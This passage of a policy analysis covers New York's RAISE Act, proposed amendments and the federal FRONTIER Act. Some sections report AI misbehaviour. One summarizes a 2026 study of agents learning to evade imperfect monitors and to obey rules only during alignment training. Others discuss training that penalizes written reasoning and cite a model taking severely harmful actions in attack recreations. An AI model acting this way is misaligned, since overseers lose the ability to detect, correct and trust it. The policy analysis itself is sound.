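Neither text plainly required Google to publish this. The run was small and not part of any production model, so it would not have appeared in a transparency report under the 2026 text. It was also not a reportable incident, because it did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The 2025 text required detailed records of the tests used to assess a frontier model, but not of experiments in how to train one.

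The position is less clear if a developer makes the same mistake with a frontier model and then releases it. If the developer knew about the mistake and still claimed that it could catch dangerous behaviour by reading the model's reasoning, the claim would probably be misleading. The developer could avoid that problem by describing its monitoring without saying how reliable the written reasoning was, but readers would then have no way of knowing about the mistake.

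### Redacting the details of training

Developers can keep many details of their training out of the documents they publish. The 2025 text defined trade secrets to include any "method, technique, process, procedure, program, or code" that was valuable because others did not know it, provided the company took reasonable steps to keep it secret. An unpublished method for alignment training would qualify. The attorney general could still have asked for a copy of the protocol that included the method.

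The 2026 text does not define trade secrets. A redaction must be "necessary" to protect the secret, so a company could not redact a method it had already described in a research paper. A reader might learn from the developer's explanation of a redaction that a framework contains a confidential passage on training, but not whether the method is effective.

But a developer may not need to redact much. The rule applies to information a developer removes from a document, and a framework that describes training in a few general sentences contains no secrets to remove. The only obstacle to writing such a general framework is the requirement to describe mitigations "in detail".

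Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, proposed a stricter system with two requirements that New York's law lacks. An independent evaluator would read the complete versions of a developer's risk report and system cards, and publish a view on whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. The public version would also have to let readers reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to the one they would reach from the complete version.

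### Whether a law should name methods

A requirement to use a named method is easier to follow than a word like "appropriate", and it would keep a developer that paid for the method from losing ground to a rival that skipped it. Some methods are also easy to inspect. For example, an official could test the "kill switch" that Hochul has suggested by using it. Alignment training is harder to inspect because, although a company can prove that it carried out the training, it is harder to prove that the model will behave differently once it is working on its own.

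*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) considers an AI agent that receives a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose, for illustration, that following the rule earns the agent 4 points on average. Breaking it earns 10 points with a 20% chance of a 20-point penalty, or 6 points on average (10 − 0.2 × 20). Training will then favour breaking the rule. If the agent learns to evade the monitor and is caught only 10% of the time, breaking the rule earns 8 points on average, so more training makes the problem worse.

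Baum argues that adding alignment training may not solve this, because an agent that can tell it apart from other training may learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. A developer could therefore do the training a law required and still release a dangerous model.

Anthropic's evidence is more encouraging. After the PyPI attack, the company found that adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation. In its recreations of parts of the attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But 30% is still high, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the original behaviour and called the subject "unsettled science".

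Other researchers are still working out how to measure what causes models to misbehave. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to quantify which training pressures make a trait more common. It says that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion. A legislature that required a training method now would be doing so before researchers had agreed on the causes of misbehavior.

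Anthropic made a similar argument in December 2025, when it warned against laws that "lock in specific technical approaches". The company has an obvious interest in keeping its freedom to choose its methods, but it has not opposed all regulation of them. When it endorsed SB 53, it said that developers should have to give more detail about their mitigations and that regulators should be able to update the rules. In June 2026 it went further and proposed that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. The 2025 text had already let the state stop a release while leaving the choice of method to the developer.

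Banning a known mistake is easier to justify than prescribing a method. A law could, for example, forbid developers to penalize a model's written reasoning during training. But Google did this by accident and then disclosed it publicly, and the threat of a fine might have led it to keep quiet. Requiring developers to disclose whether they had trained a model this way would avoid some of that problem and let outsiders judge how far to trust monitoring of the model's reasoning.

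## Whether New York can still add conduct rules

DIGIT may already have the power to require every large developer to disclose whether it penalized a model's written reasoning during training. Section 1429 of the 2026 text, in the New York State Senate's bill, lets DIGIT write rules to implement the Act and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency.

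It is much less clear that DIGIT could require a developer's mitigations to work. If DIGIT has that power, New York could add conduct rules without passing another law.

### How far DIGIT's rules could go

Section 1429 gives examples of what DIGIT might ask for: information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols, and copies of frameworks. DIGIT could make developers explain what caused an incident and what they changed afterwards, which the Act's own incident reports leave out. It could also compare old and new versions of a developer's framework.

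DIGIT could probably also define "in detail". A rule might require every framework to state which test the developer uses for each threshold, what result crosses the threshold, and who may approve a release after a bad result. A company could still comply by writing that a committee of its executives may approve any release, but readers would at least know that the company had promised nothing more.

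A rule requiring filters to stop at least 95 of 100 attacks would be harder to defend. DIGIT could cite the word "safety" in section 1429 and the legislature's finding about "due care". But the Act sets no level of safety for such a rule to implement, and the power to add requirements covers only reporting and publication.

In Boreali v. Axelrod (1987), New York's highest court struck down restrictions on smoking in indoor public places because an appointed health council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. The council had weighed health against business interests with little guidance from its statute, and the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on smoking restrictions. A developer could make a similar argument against a DIGIT rule on mitigations, and add that the legislature had passed a safeguards duty and then repealed it.

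Gounardes seems to have noticed this gap. In May 2026 he introduced *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), which would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 1, 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". DIGIT would consult developers, academics, civil society groups and the attorney general, and review the standards every year. The bill would be less necessary if section 1429 clearly allowed DIGIT to set such standards already, though it would still make setting them mandatory.

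S10456 would bring back the word "unreasonable", but an agency would have to turn it into specific standards before any company had to meet them. That would answer much of the vagueness objection to the 2025 text. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) recommended a similar approach for federal law, with agencies setting standards that could include minimum safety measures.

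The bill has two weaknesses. Its deadline is eighteen months after the Act takes effect, and developers replace their models much faster than that. Its standards would apply to frameworks and not directly to releases, so a developer could write and follow an acceptable framework and still release a model that turned out to be unreasonably dangerous.

### The officials who will carry out the Act

New York is still hiring the people who would write or enforce these rules. Hochul did not announce DIGIT's first full-time hire until September 2026, seven weeks before the office opened registration.

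The attorney general's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit will enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office and develop policy proposals. According to EconoTimes, Attorney General Letitia James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit, and was still hiring staff in mid-November.

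James's office has also looked for problems that companies do not report. Spangler writes that in September the office publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. Their tips could give the office the grounds for suspicion it needs to investigate, though the Act does not protect employees who come forward.

Shanklin (2026) reports in *New York will independently test AI models* that the research centre Hochul set up in November will test models independently. If the centre ran the same test on several developers' models, it could produce the comparable results that the 2026 text does not require. But the Act gives it no right to examine unreleased models, so it would need the developers' cooperation to test those.

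The Act's own process for moving from disclosure to stronger rules is a yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders, in which DIGIT can recommend changes to the Act. This process is slow. The reports begin in January 2028, so the legislature could not act on the first recommendations until the Act had been in force for a year.

### A return of the outside audit

Gounardes introduced S10373, which would require a yearly outside audit, on the same day as his bill on minimum standards. Wright is sponsoring the same bill in the Assembly. The sponsor's memo, reproduced in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, calls the RAISE Act a "meaningful first step" that left a "significant gap", because nobody verifies that companies follow their frameworks. The memo also criticizes how disputes over compliance "play out in the press", as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex did.

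Each large developer would have to hire a verifier and give it unredacted documents. The verifier would report on whether the developer had followed its framework, where the framework was too vague to judge, whether the redactions were lawful, and whether the developer's statements about risk conflicted with the verifier's findings. The developer could not make payment depend on the result. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days, and officials could inspect the full report. From 2029, verifiers would need accreditation from DIGIT.

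Such a verifier could have compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and told readers that the company was less sure than it sounded. METR did this in 2026, but it needed Anthropic's permission.

The check under S10373 would still be narrower than the audit that lawmakers cut in June 2025, which would have covered the safeguards duty and the deployment limit. A company could pass every year by following its own framework, even if that framework were lax.

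### RAISE Act 2.0

S10731, which Gounardes and Wright introduced at the end of October, goes much further. It covers companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. According to StateScoop, this test is meant to include well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. Safe Superintelligence, which the current revenue test may miss, could be covered if it has spent enough.

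The table compares the provisions that StateScoop and BKReader describe with the versions of the 2025 bill.

| RAISE Act 2.0 | Kind of rule | Nearest equivalent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports on computing and on how much AI research is automated | Disclosure | None |
| Notice within 72 hours of a significant rise in risk or in research automation | Disclosure | Notice within 72 hours of listed safety incidents |
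| Risk assessments every 90 days | Conduct | Tests before deployment, on no fixed timetable afterwards |
| Evaluation by state-licensed examiners | Conduct, since a developer must submit to it | The yearly audit, cut before the vote |
| DIGIT may limit computing for training and automated research | Conduct | None |
| The attorney general may ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including deployment in New York | Conduct | The deployment limit and the injunction clause |

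The last two provisions could stop a developer from doing something dangerous even if it had disclosed everything and followed its framework. The old deployment limit, in the 2025 text, prohibited unreasonably risky releases without any official having to act first. Under the new bill, as StateScoop describes it, DIGIT or a court would have to impose the restriction. A developer would know more exactly what it could not do, but the state would have to notice the danger in time.

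The new powers would also apply earlier than the deployment limit, because DIGIT could restrict computing while a model was still in training.

Suppose a developer reports that AI agents now do most of its research, and an examiner finds that the developer's staff can no longer check the agents' work. DIGIT might cap the computing available to those agents until the checks improve. Officials can measure computing use much more easily than they can judge whether a risk is unreasonable. But a cap limits what a model can do only roughly, because a developer that learned to train equally capable models with half the computing could offset a 50% cut.

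The test for imposing a cap could also cause problems. StateScoop paraphrases it as whether the cap is "necessary to reduce catastrophic risks." Almost any cut in computing might reduce the risk a little, so DIGIT and the courts would have to decide how much risk reduction justifies a cut of a given size. The bill would therefore move some of the uncertainty about "unreasonable risk" from developers to regulators. This is probably an improvement, because a regulator can set a number and announce it in advance.

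Ben Snyder of Encode AI told StateScoop that the examiners were among the most important provisions. He said they would need the same technical background as the companies' own researchers, so that companies could not "run circles around them". Finding enough such people may be hard. METR's study of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. If examiners reviewed every risk assessment that thoroughly, they would hardly finish one before the next arrived, 90 days after the last.

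The fines would also be much larger. BKReader reports maximums of $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, whereas the current Act applies those amounts per violation. If delaying a release would cost a developer $100 million, a fine of $1 million a day would match that loss after 100 days. But for a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, $1 million is less than 4% of daily revenue.

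In early November the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. It needs a majority in both houses and the governor's signature to become law. The governor could demand the same kind of rewrite that removed the deployment limit in 2025.

Hochul has approved some conduct rules, however. In July she ordered a year-long halt to the construction of large data centres, and on October 28 she signed a law, co-sponsored by Bores, that prohibits AI companion chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm in users under 18. Both measures are specific about what they forbid, which fits her complaint that the 2025 text was not specific enough. She might accept a limit on computing more readily than another ban on unreasonable risk.

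### The kill switch

In September, Hochul herself suggested a stronger safeguard, an AI "kill switch." Spangler writes that the state could "investigate" such safeguards, but the summary above the article uses the word "require." Only a requirement would be a conduct rule, and Hochul has not published a proposal for one.

A bill in Congress from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require covered developers to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. New York would probably need a new statute to impose the same requirement, though DIGIT could perhaps require developers to disclose whether they have that ability.

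A kill switch would help most when a model misbehaves on the developer's own computers and somebody notices. It would have shortened the attack on Hugging Face only if OpenAI's staff had known of a reason to use it. It would do little about a model whose weights the company had published, because other people would be running their own copies, and it would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

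### What Illinois adds

The Illinois law, SB 315, has no deployment limit for New York to copy. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, "no law on the books" in any of the three states requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately.

Illinois may go further than New York on outside audits. The sponsor's summary of the federal FRONTIER Act lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws the act would override, and the override covers third-party audits as well as transparency and incident reporting. Neither California nor New York requires audits, so they were probably included because of the Illinois law or in anticipation of bills like S10373. Even if auditors checked compliance strictly, each company would still set its own standard.

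### Federal challenges to state laws

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with his policy. Only Congress or a court can override New York's Act, so the task force has to win its cases on a legal ground other than the order, such as the argument that a state is regulating commerce beyond its borders.

That argument would be stronger against some conduct rules than others. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. A court order against deploying a model in New York would resemble that ban. A DIGIT limit on training in a Texas data centre would be harder to defend, because it would control work done entirely in another state.

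Disclosure rules are also legally vulnerable, because companies can object to them as compelled speech. *Congress moves at tech pace* predicts such a challenge to the FRONTIER Act's transparency duties, which are similar to New York's. If a court struck down part of the RAISE Act, a severability clause would keep the rest in force.

Congress could do more damage to New York's law than the task force could. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They turned part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in late July (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight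 bill introduced in House*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter than New York's law in several ways. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year. They would also have to treat a theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt, the rule Gounardes lost in his negotiations with Hochul.

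For the largest developers, licensed organizations would also assess whether mitigations were adequate. Under the bill, mitigations are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. The 2025 text left the courts to decide on a test. The bill's test is not demanding. A model expected to bring $10 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, because the expected harm is $5 billion.

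Because the override covers transparency, audits and incident reporting, it would displace most of the current RAISE Act and much of RAISE Act 2.0. It might not affect the proposed court orders against deployment or limits on computing. New York could then find it easier to forbid a model's release than to require a report about it. Developers would surely argue that a state ban interferes with the federal system for assessing the same risks, and courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces state rules it does not mention. The override leaves general state law in place, so lawsuits like California's case against OpenAI could probably continue.

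If Congress passed a law that did not override state rules, New York could reduce duplication between the two by designating federal rules as equivalent to its own. But the RAISE Act allows this only for incident reporting, not for frameworks or transparency reports.

### The position in December 2026

All these bills will lapse unless lawmakers pass them in the next few weeks. New York's two-year legislative session ends with the year, and the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In January, Gounardes and Wright would have to reintroduce RAISE Act 2.0, and Obernolte and Trahan the FRONTIER Act, under new numbers.

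The RAISE Act's disclosure duties do not depend on any of this and begin on January 1. DIGIT can start adding to them by rule, but a new limit on what developers may release or train will almost certainly need another vote by the state legislature.
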